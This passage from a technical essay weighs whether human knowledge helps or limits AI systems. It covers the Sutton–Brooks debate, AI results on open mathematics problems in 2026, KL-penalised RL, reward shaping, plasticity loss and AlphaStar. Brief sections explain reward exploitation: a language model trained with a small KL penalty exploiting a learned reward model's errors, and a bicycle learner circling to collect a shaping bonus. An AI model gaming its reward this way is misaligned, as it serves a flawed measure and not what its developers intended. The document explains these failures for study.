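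A week after Sutton's essay appeared in March 2019, the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* that the systems Sutton admired still contained human design. People designed convolution so that an image network could recognise an object anywhere in the picture. Brooks thought that making the network learn this for itself would take many times more computation. He also described a network for self-driving cars that mistook a stop sign with pieces of tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. A person wouldn't make that error, because stop signs are red and speed limit signs are white, but the network had not learned to work out an object's real colour from the colours in a camera image.

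Developers could fix this with more labelled pictures, but people would have to decide what the pictures should teach and label them accordingly. Brooks counts this as building in knowledge, just as much as writing a colour-correction stage by hand. People also choose the network's architecture and training method. He calls it "sleight of hand" to claim that AI has succeeded without human knowledge when the human work has only moved elsewhere. The same may be true of RL for language models. Rogers cites Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, as arguing that RL currently takes more knowledge engineering than the original training on text.

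Brooks is right that human ingenuity is everywhere in successful systems, but that doesn't show that each part of it improves the final result. Most of his remaining points are about resources. He worried about enormous data sets, slower progress in chips, and self-driving cars whose computers used about 2,500 watts when a brain uses 20. These are reasons why learning everything from data might take too many resources, but they aren't evidence about how well the resulting system would perform if a company had enough of them.

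Sutton accepts part of this argument. In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he described language models as "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge" and agreed that they do better the more of it they receive. But he still expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them. He and Rogers therefore agree that language models rely on human knowledge, but disagree about whether anything could replace it.

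Patel pressed Sutton with an example from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. To live by hunting seals in the Arctic, a person has to know how to make the bait, find the seal and prepare the meat without being poisoned, and nobody can work all this out alone. A culture discovers it over many generations, and each young hunter has to imitate the elders before trying improvements. Sutton agreed but called such learning a small addition to the trial and error that people share with other animals. The example is most convincing for tasks where one learner gets few attempts and mistakes are dangerous. An AI system with a good simulator can make millions of attempts safely, so it may not need to learn from people first.

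### The mathematics results of 2026

Mathematics provides the best evidence that human knowledge can be a source of exceptional ability. Results on open problems are more convincing than benchmark results because there is no human solution to copy. People have already written the answers to benchmark questions, and Rogers notes that OpenAI had exclusive access to data from FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, when it obtained its results there.

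In August 2026 OpenAI reported solutions to ten major open problems in pure mathematics and theoretical computer science. The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026), in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, found the results extraordinarily impressive. But he doubted that language models were better than all people at every part of mathematics, because models that good, working as fast as they do, would have produced many more results.

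Two months later, on 6 October, OpenAI posted 722 papers on 372 open problems, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). The model had been given about 4,000 problems and solved or made progress on roughly 9% of them. It fully solved 63% of the 372 and proved special cases of another 27%. For 42%, the release included a complete proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took as much computing power as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro use.

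Then, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's Claude models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that was perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. According to *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026), Alpöge published a formal proof in Lean the same day, with 17 million lines of code.

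*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. AI systems and people resolved 32 of the top 100 in the six months to early December, more than in all of 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four. According to Techno | Phil | oSoph's *Mathematical Proofs by AI* (2026), people working without AI produced only seven of the 95 solutions among the top 300 in 2026.

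Only 78 of the 372 results in OpenAI's release, or 21%, were counterexamples. Searching for counterexamples can require more computing power than understanding, but such searches don't account for most of the models' results. For the top 300 problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results and a quarter of the results people had obtained over the previous decade.

The proofs draw heavily on human mathematics. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer describes a technique he had used several times, which replaces a geometric space with a related object from another branch of mathematics. He found this technique, and two papers based on it, in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that he thought could hardly be more different. Another paper in the release proved a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis that had also seemed far out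 of reach. Leech and colleagues report that the paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible.

Other proofs differ greatly from what experts would have tried. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) quotes his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked for years toward proving the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. She said OpenAI's proof uses a "completely new bizarre code", and she still suspects that a more natural proof exists. The release also settled the Unitary Synthesis Problem, which Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg posed in 2007. It asks whether a quantum computer could carry out any quantum operation efficiently if it had access to a suitable source of classical information. The answer is yes, although most experts had expected it to be no.

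These results refute the simple idea of a human ceiling, that a system that learns from people can never outperform them. OpenAI does not describe how it trained the model, but the model writes papers in English that use the human literature, so it must have learned from human text. That text contained no solution to these problems, and on unitary synthesis it probably contained mostly the wrong guess. A model can go beyond what people knew because it can combine ideas from thousands of specialists who never read each other's work, try many more approaches than a person could, and check the results. Training that rewards correct proofs can then make the model use successful approaches more often.

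But the results cannot show that a system without human text would do worse, because nobody has tried such a system on the same problems with similar computing power. It might solve none of them, or it might solve some of the roughly 3,600 on which OpenAI's model made no reported progress. We cannot tell from the release whether those problems are just very hard or whether human habits of thought led the model away from the solutions to some of them.

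Human knowledge is also an unusually good starting point in mathematics. As djbinder observes, mathematics is cumulative, and a theorem stays proved. The theorems in a model's training text have therefore already passed a strict test, unlike the opening moves that Go players learned from their teachers. Mathematicians' tastes and expectations have not passed such a test, but a proof checker will accept a correct proof that goes against them. In his interview with Patel, Sutton also distinguished mathematics, where a system works out the consequences of assumptions and can have a clear goal, from the physical world, where it has to learn what its actions will do. Success in mathematics is weaker evidence about priors in robotics or medicine, where inherited beliefs are less reliable and errors are harder to detect.

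### The view that it depends

Michael Nielsen, who calls himself an outsider to the field, replied to Sutton's essay with "well, it depends". His main example is Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Kasparov. It examined up to about 200 million positions a second, which supports Sutton's account. But it judged positions using about 8,000 features, many based on expert knowledge. One feature concerned rooks, which are usually stronger on a file with no pawns in their way. Deep Blue gave a rook about half of that benefit if the pawn blocking it might be able to capture an enemy pawn. Its designers thought this rule was critically important in the second game of the 1997 match.

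Nielsen guesses that a program built like AlphaZero would have lost badly to Deep Blue in 1997. He has no evidence, but the guess is very plausible because AlphaZero learned from millions of games, which computers of the time could not have played quickly enough. Sutton claims that general methods win "ultimately", but a researcher can't tell from this whether that means five years or fifty. Until general methods win, a mixture of human knowledge and computation may be best.

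The amount of data matters in the same way. Nielsen quotes the physicist Kyle Cranmer on lattice field theory, in which physicists represent the fields of particle physics on a grid of points. Ordinary deep learning was almost hopeless on some of these problems but worked when researchers built in the symmetries of the physics. An exact symmetry, like a proved theorem, can guide a system without misleading it. Cranmer suspected that a system might need exponentially more data to learn the symmetries itself. Danilo Rezende of DeepMind agreed, and suggested that the bitter lesson applies more in fields where knowledge is weak or hard to express mathematically.

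A reader commenting on Brooks's post wrote that the trick is to encode knowledge that rules out wrong solutions without ruling out right ones, and added that it is not at all obvious how to find such knowledge. A prior that does this can stay in place permanently without doing harm. If a prior also rules out some good solutions, it matters whether later training can undo it. RL can undo a prior learned from demonstrations, but not one built in as a fixed search rule.

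Prior knowledge is also safer when the system can find out that the knowledge is wrong. Sutton gave Patel a strict version of this argument. He said prior knowledge is an initial belief about the truth, so there has to be some truth to compare it with. In RL, reward provides that standard, so people can tell the system what they think is right, and experience will confirm or correct it. In his view, ordinary conversation has no such standard, so a language model can't detect mistakes in what it learned from people. This condition explains much of the difference between mathematics, where a computer can check a proof, and advice about how to live.

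*Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (2025) supports the verifier condition with a theorem. The paper compares two ways of improving a base model, which is a language model trained only to predict text. One trains the model to imitate an expert's answers, and the other uses rewards or some other check on the model's own answers. Let H be the amount of computation the model may use on an answer. For a certain class of rewards and enough training data, there are base models for which the second method beats every form of pure imitation by a factor that grows at least as fast as √H, ignoring logarithmic terms. Increasing H a hundredfold would then raise the guaranteed advantage about tenfold. The theorem doesn't show that this holds for every base model. It also isn't evidence against starting from human text, because both methods begin with the same base model.

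Rogers ends with a conditional claim of her own, which is easier to defend than the idea that all ability comes from people. She thinks a system cannot avoid depending on human knowledge when that knowledge is a large part of what it has to model, as opposed to physics or abstract logic alone. Language and customs change, unlike the rules of chess, so the system will keep needing new contributions from people. Learning from experience in such areas can also harm people in a way that learning from games does not. If a company trained a customer service system by letting it experiment on customers, its mistakes would hurt those customers.

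Sutton told Patel that combining the two approaches, by starting with human knowledge and then adding scalable methods, has always turned out badly in practice. That is no longer a fair summary, because OpenAI's mathematical model and Nvidia's Ultra-CC both started from human text and their results are among the best in AI. Sutton could still be right that a system built on experience alone will overtake them.

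The more serious weakness of the conditional view is that "it depends" can explain any result after the fact. To be useful, the view has to predict when a prior will do harm. Together, these arguments suggest that a prior lowers final performance when it excludes good solutions, later training cannot undo its effect, the system has enough data and computation to find something better, and success can be measured reliably enough to detect the improvement. If any of these conditions is missing, the harm should be smaller or absent.

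### Questions that would separate the views

1. If two copies of a system differ only in whether they have a certain prior, and both train until they stop improving, which is better? If human knowledge holds systems back in general, the copy without the prior should usually win. If human knowledge is the source of ability, that copy should never catch up. The conditional view predicts that the winner will vary from task to task, in line with the conditions above.

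2. As computation increases, does the benefit of a prior only shrink to zero, or does it turn negative? Researchers could repeat the comparison with ten and then a hundred times as much training.

3. Does it matter whether the system can unlearn the prior? The same human knowledge could enter one system as demonstrations at the start of training and another as a permanent restriction. If only the restriction does lasting harm, developers have little reason to avoid human examples. If the demonstrations also leave a permanent mark after long RL, the worry about human data is much more serious.

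4. Can a system that has never seen human text solve open problems in mathematics? It would need formal statements of the problems, a proof checker and as much computing power as the models that learned from text. AlphaProof does not answer this, because it started with human proofs. If the new system solved problems that text-trained models could not, that would be good evidence that human text had been limiting them.

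5. When people decide what counts as success, can experience replace human examples? Silver and Sutton expect measured consequences, such as a user's health, to provide most of what a system needs. Rogers expects that it will go on needing knowledge from people. A fair test would give both kinds of system the same access to people and the same feedback, and then see how well each did with people it had not met.

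## How a prior changes learning speed and the final result

A prior can help a system find its first rewards sooner, though a system without the prior may still catch up. A prior can also change which behaviour training favours, so that the system settles on worse behaviour however long it trains. Sometimes it makes the network itself less able to learn from later experience.

### Finding the first reward

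Suppose a task consists of 20 choices between two options, and the learner gets a reward only if all 20 are right. A learner that chooses at random succeeds with probability (1/2)²⁰, or about once in a million attempts. RL can't improve the learner before the first success, because every failed attempt earns the same reward of zero. If imitating demonstrations first makes the learner right 90% of the time on each choice, it succeeds with probability 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12, or about once in eight attempts. RL can then begin to reinforce the right choices almost immediately.

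With enough attempts, both learners can reach a perfect score, and the prior changes only the speed. But if training is limited to 100,000 attempts, the random learner has about a 9% chance of getting even one reward. If the task has 60 choices, a random learner making a million attempts a second would need about 37,000 years, on average, to succeed once. The learner with the prior would still succeed about once in 560 attempts. In practice, the prior has raised final performance, because the other learner can't be trained long enough to catch up.

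A prior can help even if it is wrong in places. Suppose that in the 20-choice task it lowers the learner's chance of picking the right option at one step to 10%. The learner still succeeds about once in 74 attempts, roughly 14,000 times as often as random play. But if the prior lowers that chance to zero, the learner never succeeds.

*The Blindfolded Controller* (Khan, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) compared RL with and without a prior on seven small tasks. The prior came from a decision model, a pretrained model that reads a description of a situation and chooses from a list of actions. The researchers trained one network to imitate these choices and then improved it with RL. They trained a second network from random weights, using the same design, settings and number of RL steps.

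In Mountain Car, a car has to reach a flag on a hill. RL from scratch learned to stand still and scored 0. Moving slightly reduces the reward, and the network had never reached the flag, so standing still was the best behaviour it had found. The network with the prior scored 93, slightly above the decision model's 88. In a maze of four rooms, RL from scratch scored 0 after two million steps, while the network with the prior scored about 0.7. The decision model alone scored 0.76 in the maze, so all of the success there came from the prior.

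The prior made much less difference in a highway driving task, where rewards are easy to find. RL from scratch scored 21.7, and two versions with the prior scored 21.5 and 22.9. In a parking task, one version with the prior scored better than RL from scratch (−15.6 against −16.9), and the other scored worse (−26.2). But RL from scratch crashed into a wall in every episode, while the networks with the prior parked about three quarters of the time during training.

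All these results are for a fixed amount of training, and RL from scratch might have solved the maze with more. More of the same training might not have helped the Mountain Car network, because it had settled on a behaviour that kept it away from the reward.

### What recorded data can guarantee

Random play is a poor way to explore. If a wrong choice in the 20-choice task visibly ended the attempt, a learner that remembered its failures would find one right choice from each failure and succeed by the 21st attempt at the latest. The advantage of a prior therefore depends partly on how well the learner would have explored without it.

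Xie, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Finetuning*, worked this out for tasks with a limited number of states (situations) and actions. Their learner can practise the task and has access to an existing policy (a rule for choosing actions), which might come from imitating people. To measure how well this policy covers the best one, they divided how often the best policy takes each action in each state at each step by how often the existing policy does. They called the largest ratio C\*. In the 20-choice task, the best policy always makes every choice correctly, while a policy that makes each choice correctly 90% of the time gets all 20 right in about 12% of attempts, so C\* is about 8.2.

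Let S be the number of states, A the number of actions, H the number of steps in an attempt, and ε the shortfall from the best possible score that developers will accept. Ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, the number of attempts needed is:

- H³SC\*/ε² if the learner collects data with the existing policy and learns only from that
- H³SA/ε² if the learner ignores the existing policy and explores efficiently from scratch
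- at least H³S·min(C\*, A)/ε² for any method, including methods that combine the two

The lower limit means that, in the worst case, combining the existing policy's attempts with exploration from scratch does not save much compared with using the better of the two alone. The 20-choice task has only two actions at each step, and 8.2 is greater than 2, so the theory favours exploring from scratch even though the existing policy is right 90% of the time. With 50 actions at each step and the same accuracy, it would favour learning from the existing policy.

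The learner ends up within ε of the best policy whichever method it uses, and a good existing policy gets it there faster. If the existing policy never takes a step that the best policy needs, C\* is infinite and the learner has to explore from scratch. So in this theory a prior cannot lower final performance, because the learner can ignore it.

Combining an existing policy's data with new exploration does help when the policy is good for only part of the task. Xie and colleagues designed a method for cases where the existing policy covers the best policy up to a certain step, and proved that it sometimes needs fewer attempts than either learning from the existing policy's data or exploring from scratch. *Reward-agnostic Fine-tuning* (2023) also reported that using recorded data and new experience together can provably reduce the number of attempts needed.

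Most interesting tasks have too many states to list. *Hybrid RL* (Song, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) introduced Hy-Q, an algorithm for such tasks that learns to estimate the total future reward each action will bring. In each round, Hy-Q acts on its current estimates, adds the new experience to the recorded data, and refits the estimates to all of it. The recorded data show where distant rewards are. New experience corrects overestimates, because Hy-Q tries the actions it overrates and observes the results.

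Song and colleagues proved that Hy-Q learns efficiently if the recordings cover some good policy and if the task and the functions that represent the estimates meet certain technical conditions. The recordings can also include a lot of bad play, because Hy-Q uses them to learn what actions lead to and does not have to copy them. Under the same conditions, researchers knew of no computationally efficient algorithm that used only recorded data or only new experience.

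The Hy-Q experiments used Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very rare rewards, and three sets of 100,000 recorded steps. One set came entirely from a strong policy, and the others contained 20% and 50% random play. Hy-Q learned nearly ten times as fast as Random Network Distillation, an exploration method designed with this game in mind. Imitation alone did reasonably well with the two better sets but failed completely when half the play was random. A method that learned values from the recordings without any new play failed on all three sets.

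### Penalties for leaving a reference policy

Hy-Q can abandon the recorded behaviour whenever it estimates that different behaviour would work better. Language models often have less freedom during RL because developers penalise them for moving away from a reference policy, a fixed pattern of behaviour often learned from people. This penalty keeps the prior in the objective throughout training.

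Write π₀(y) for the probability that the reference policy gives answer y, π(y) for the probability that the trained model gives it, and R(y) for its reward. Training tries to maximise

Σ π(y)R(y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y)/π₀(y)]

The sum on the left is the average reward. The sum multiplied by β is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model has moved from the reference policy. A larger β increases the penalty for moving away.

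*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best policy in a few steps. The probabilities have to add up to 1, so add the term λ(Σ π(y) − 1) to the objective. Then differentiate with respect to π(y) and set the result to zero:

R(y) − β(log[π(y)/π₀(y)] + 1) + λ = 0

Rearranging gives log π(y) = log π₀(y) + R(y)/β + c, where c is the same for every answer. Taking exponentials gives

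π\*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(R(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The best policy is therefore the reference policy, reweighted by an exponential function of the reward. Physicists know this form as the Boltzmann distribution. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), control theorists were using it by 2007, and researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it for themselves.

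Suppose people choose A, which has a reward of 0.5, 99% of the time, and B, which has a reward of 1, only 1% of the time. If the reference policy copies them exactly, the odds of B against A after training are

π\*(B)/π\*(A) = (0.01/0.99) · exp(0.5/β)

| β | Probability of B | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6% | 0.51 |
| 0.1 | 60% | 0.80 |
| 0.05 | 99.6% | 0.998 |
| Close to 0 | Almost 100% | Almost 1 |

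With β = 1, the trained model is almost as conventional as the people it learned from, even though B is twice as good. Longer training will not help, because the model has already reached the optimum of its objective.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets this formula as a belief update, with the reference policy as the prior and the reward as the evidence. In ordinary learning, more observations eventually outweigh a prior unless it rules something out completely. Here, however, developers fix the weight of the evidence when they choose β, so more training only brings the model closer to the same compromise between the prior and the reward.

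Reducing β solves the problem only for answers that the reference policy can already give. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that as β approaches zero, the best policy concentrates on the highest-reward answers among those the reference policy supports. If a third option, C, has a reward of 100 but a reference probability of zero, the formula gives 0 × exp(100/β) = 0 for any positive β, so the model never chooses C.

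Language models rarely give an answer a probability of exactly zero, but a tiny probability can have much the same effect. If B had a reference probability of one in a billion, a model that explored by sampling would need about a billion answers to come across it once. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, proved a general version of this limit. They defined coverage, C, as the largest value of π\*(y)/π₀(y) over all prompts and answers. For a simplified class of language models that explore by sampling, any algorithm needs at least on the order of

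min{C, exp(R_max/β)}

samples, where R_max is the largest possible reward. In the A and B example with β = 0.1, C is 0.60/0.01, or 60. For the one-in-a-billion answer, it could approach a billion if β were small enough.

Foster and colleagues note that an existing algorithm can keep the number of reward checks fairly small, however poor the base model's coverage is. But there is no known way to find the informative answers to check with a reasonable amount of computation. The search becomes feasible when the base model already gives good answers occasionally, which is how training on human text can raise the level that RL reaches with realistic computing resources.

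Making β as small as possible would be best if the reward were always accurate. But when a learned reward model scores the answers, a model trained with a small β can find answers that exploit the reward model's errors. *From Approximation to Emergence* gives this as a reason for the penalty. Suppose the reward of 1 for B in the original example were a mistake and its true value were 0. The penalty would then improve the final result. With β = 1 the model would earn an average true reward of 0.49, but with β close to zero it would choose B almost every time and earn almost nothing.

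A very small β can also make a model's answers less varied. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers rewards that only mark answers as valid or invalid. In theory, the best policy keeps the reference policy's variety among the valid answers. But a real network may be unable to represent that policy, and training with a small β then pushes it toward giving only a few valid answers. The network earns a nearly perfect reward but loses most of the variety that the penalty was meant to preserve.

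### Extra rewards and the circling bicycle

Reward shaping can also let people's ideas about a task change what training aims for. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) wanted a learner to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded it for riding toward the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The learner rode in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, because it was rewarded on the part of each circle that led toward the goal and lost nothing on the way back.

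*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) gives a small numerical example. A bicycle moves between four points on a road, and each move earns −1. From the last point it can reach the goal, which is worth 100. If a designer adds a bonus of 3 for every move forward, that move earns −1 + 3 = 2, while a move back still earns −1. Going forward and back again therefore earns 1 point in total. If future rewards count as much as immediate ones, the learner always gains by doing this once more before finishing, so it has no reason ever to reach the goal.

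Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a way of adding rewards that avoids this. The developer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which can be any estimate of how promising the state is. The extra reward for moving from state s to state s′ is

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, the factor by which a reward loses value for each step of delay. The theorem states that adding F leaves the set of best policies unchanged.

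To see why, add up the extra rewards over a whole attempt that visits states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_T. After discounting, each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so everything between the start and the end cancels:

Σ γᵗ[γΦ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the potential is zero in the final state, the total is −Φ(s₀) whatever the learner does. Every policy's score changes by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. The same holds for an attempt that never ends if γ is less than 1 and the potentials are bounded, because discounting shrinks the final term to zero.

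In Klassen's example, suitable potentials for the four points on the road are 0, 3, 6 and 9, with 9 for the goal as well. A move forward still earns 2 points, but a move back now loses 1 + 3 = 4 points. Going forward and back therefore loses 2 points, as it did without any bonus. Every route to the goal gains the same 9 extra points, so the shortest route is the best again.

Ng and colleagues also proved that any bonus that doesn't come from a potential will make a worse policy look best in some task, so a developer can't be sure such a bonus is safe without knowing more about the task. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the theorem by identifying every reward change that preserves the best policies of a given task. A developer who already knows the task well may therefore have other safe choices, but people usually add bonuses because they don't know what the best policy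 looks like.

Wiewiora (2003) proved that a learner that receives these bonuses makes the same updates as one that instead adds the potential to its initial estimates of how much reward each action will bring. Potential-based shaping is therefore an initial guess that experience can correct, whereas the bicycle bonus changed the task.

A well-chosen potential can save a lot of learning time. If it equaled the best total reward obtainable from each state, learning would be easy, because the immediate rewards and bonuses would be enough to identify the best action. Ng and colleagues tested an approximation of this in a grid where the learner had to walk to the opposite corner and each move worked as intended 80% of the time. They estimated the number of moves still needed by dividing the distance to the goal by 0.8, and used the negative of that number as the potential.

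Yet *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* notes that most successful RL in robotics has used simpler bonuses that lack this guarantee. This can be a reasonable choice because the theorem is about the best policy, which a real learner may never get near. Suppose a bonus for staying upright makes the ideal running style slightly slower, but a robot trained without the bonus never learns to stand. The robot trained with the bonus will perform better after any realistic amount of training, although its highest possible score on the original task is lower.

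### Lasting effects of early training

Early training can do harm even when the objective stays the same and nothing rules out the best solution. It does so by reducing the network's plasticity, which is its ability to change in response to new training.

Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, showed that early training had a lasting effect in image recognition. They split a training set at random into two halves. One network trained on the first half until it stopped improving and then on all the images, which is called a warm start. Another network trained on all the images from random weights. Both fitted the training images equally well, but the warm-started network was usually worse at recognising new ones.

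| Network and optimiser | Images | Accuracy from random weights | Accuracy after a warm start |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, SGD | CIFAR-10 | 56.2% | 51.7% |
| ResNet, Adam | CIFAR-10 | 78.0% | 74.4% |
| ResNet, Adam | CIFAR-100 | 41.4% | 35.0% |
| ResNet, Adam | SVHN | 93.6% | 93.5% |
| Three-layer network, Adam | SVHN | 76.7% | 69.4% |
| Logistic regression, SGD | CIFAR-10 | 40.5% | 39.6% |

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small photographs, and SVHN contains pictures of house numbers. SGD and Adam are common methods for adjusting a network's weights. Logistic regression, a much simpler model, was not significantly harmed. Its training problem has no inferior solutions where training can get stuck, so the starting point matters much less.

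This result is surprising because both halves of the data came from the same collection, so wrong information in the prior cannot explain the harm. Just a few passes through the first half were enough to cause it. However, Ash and Adams did not use data augmentation (training on altered copies of images) or lower the learning rate during training. The accuracies were well below what such networks can reach on these photographs, so the gap may be smaller in a carefully tuned system.

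Of the many combinations of learning rate and batch size tested, some closed the gap. But these runs took about as long as training from scratch, and their final weights bore little relation to the weights from the first half of training. The network had recovered by largely forgetting its early training. Standard methods for preventing overfitting helped somewhat but did not close the gap.

Ash and Adams got better results when they multiplied every weight by a number between 0 and 1 and added a little random noise before adding new images. With a factor of 0.6, the network was as accurate as one trained from scratch and learned much faster. They think this works because an ordinary warm start leaves the network very confident about the old images, so new images produce much larger corrections than old ones, which unbalances training. Shrinking the weights reduces this confidence while mostly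 preserving what the network has learned.

They also trained networks on one collection of images before training them on another. This often helped when the second collection was small, but with enough data, training from random weights frequently gave better results. Which of two network designs performs better can also change as the amount of data grows. When the two collections were very different, training from random weights was sometimes better at every size.

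A further problem in RL is that a learner's current behaviour determines the data it learns from next. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) used the term "primacy bias" for the tendency to overfit early experience in a way that damages later learning. They had a simulated four-legged robot collect 100 data points, updated its networks 100,000 times on them, and then resumed normal training. The robot had still not recovered after almost a million new steps.

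Nobody would train a robot that way in practice, so the researchers also tried a milder version, with nine network updates for every step in the environment. The robot again did badly. The researchers then took the data the robot had collected and used it to train a new network, which quickly approached the best possible performance. The data was therefore good enough to learn from, but the robot's original network could no longer do so.

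The remedy was to reset part or all of the network to random weights at regular intervals while keeping the stored experience. On 26 Atari games with a limited amount of play, resets raised the typical score of an algorithm called SPR from 0.380 to 0.478, on a scale where 1 is human level. On simulated control tasks, two other algorithms improved from 501 to 656 and from 569 to 762, out of a possible 1,000. Performance dropped after each reset but recovered within a few thousand steps. Erasing the stored experience as well badly hurt performance, so the benefit came from discarding the old weights.

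These systems all learned from scratch, so primacy bias is not specific to human knowledge. A self-taught system can suffer from its own poor early play. Loss of plasticity may not be the whole explanation. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes it from a different failure, in which a network's estimates of future reward become unstable. That instability was catastrophic wherever it occurred, while lost plasticity and overfitting to early data usually caused only gradual declines. Unstable estimates may have caused some of the total collapse after 100,000 updates.

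The same experiments found that networks lose most of their plasticity very early in training, particularly when their observations are noisy. The loss of plasticity after each reset became smaller with repeated resets, and eventually negligible. The pattern remained when layer normalisation, which keeps the signals inside a network at a steady scale, was added, and a drop still occurred after every reset. It may therefore make sense to reset networks often at the beginning and rarely afterwards.

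The most direct evidence about priors comes from Huang, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Plasticity Matters in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a simulated ant to navigate a maze from recorded data for 250,000, 500,000, one million or two million steps, then let it practise for itself. The four versions performed about equally well before practice, but the longer they had trained on the recordings, the less they improved with practice. The two that had trained longest hardly improved at all. Developers often continue imitation training well after scores level off because it seems harmless, and language models could have the same problem.

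Huang and colleagues used the share of a network's units that respond to an input as a rough measure of plasticity. This share kept falling after performance had levelled off, and networks with a higher share gained more from practice. The correlation alone doesn't prove that inactive units caused the smaller gains, because longer training also changes networks in many other ways.

REFIT is a method designed to restore plasticity without losing the prior. It trains a fresh network to copy the old one's behaviour, keeping a random selection of units frozen at their initial values until practice begins. Across 16 tasks, REFIT raised the total score of one standard algorithm from 826 to 1,119 and that of another from 831 to 1,000. It improved the first algorithm on every task but made the second worse on three.

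A small test with two reward peaks shows what this means for a prior that points to the wrong solution. The recorded data covered only the lower peak. An ordinary network that had trained on this data for a long time stayed near that peak during practice, and adding expert data helped it move away only slowly. A REFIT network, which had not trained on the data for as long, also began by copying the inferior behaviour but then moved past it and kept improving.

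## Video games: human play against learning from scratch

AlphaGo Zero received the full board position as input and could search ahead with a perfect simulator. Most video games allow neither. Opponents are often out of sight, a player may have to act several times a second, and the first reward may come only after hundreds of correct actions. If the conditional view is right, human knowledge should help most in the games where rewards are hardest to find.

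### StarCraft II

StarCraft II is a war game in which two players gather resources, build bases and command armies in real time. Each player sees only what is near their own units. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues describe DeepMind's AlphaStar in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*. AlphaStar chooses among about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step and takes thousands of actions in a game.

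New strategies are hard to discover by self-play in such a game. Suppose an agent has learned to fight well with ground units. If it tries building aircraft, it will use them badly at first and lose more often, so training will make it less likely to build them again. To get past this stage, it would need a precise sequence of decisions over thousands of steps, which random exploration is very unlikely to produce.

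DeepMind therefore used human games in three ways:

1. AlphaStar first learned to predict players' actions in 971,000 replays from the top 22% of players, and then in 16,000 games won by much stronger ones.
2. During RL, the imitated policy became the reference policy, with a penalty for moving away from it.
3. The team summarised each replay by the first 20 buildings and units the player made and by everything that appeared later. In some training games, the agent received the summary of a random human game and earned extra reward for following that strategy. In others it was free to choose its own.

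After imitation alone, AlphaStar's average rating was above 84% of ranked players. It then spent 44 days in a league of agents that trained against each other, some of which trained only to find weaknesses in the others. Its final rating was above 99.8% of ranked players, so starting from human play did not keep it near the level of the people it had copied. But it was not clearly superhuman. Its rating with the best of the game's three factions was 6,275, below the rating of about 6,335 held by a professional player on the team.

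Vinyals and colleagues also ran an ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a system to see what each contributes. On the rating scale, a bot that never acts is rated 0, the game's built-in Very Easy bot 418 and its Elite bot 603.

| Use of human data | Rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation without RL | 936 |
| Imitation, then RL | 1,020 |
| Imitation, then RL with the penalty | 1,400 |
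| Imitation, then RL with the penalty and the strategy summaries | 1,540 |

Without human data, the agent was weaker than the Very Easy bot. The comparison was controlled, but it used only one map and one pairing of factions, and it stopped after 10 billion steps. Vinyals and colleagues report a processing speed that implies about 190 billion steps for an agent in the full league, roughly 19 times as many. The agent without human data had barely begun to learn, so we cannot tell from its rating where it would have levelled off.

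More surprisingly, RL added 464 points to imitation when the agent was penalised for moving away from human play, but only 84 points without the penalty. Such a penalty can keep a system from taking rare but better actions. Here it did more good than harm, probably because it kept the agent practising many strategies that it would otherwise have dropped. It might still limit performance in much longer training.

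A later project needed even more human knowledge. In *TStarBot-X*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020) tried to reproduce AlphaStar's method while generating games at 1/73 of its speed. Their agent started from 309,571 human replays, but within days it settled on one of two early attacks. They then trained separate imitators on replays of particular strategies and used these imitators as starting points for some of the opponents in the league. They also wrote if-then rules for basic facts, such as which building a unit requires, and trained the agent to follow them. With these additions and a change to the RL algorithm, the agent won 35 of 36 games against four expert players, two of them Grandmasters.

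No agent trained from scratch appears to have matched AlphaStar in the full game of StarCraft II. Human data greatly sped up learning in the game. It has also raised the level that agents reach with the computing power used so far, though no one has done a full-length training run without it.

### Dota 2

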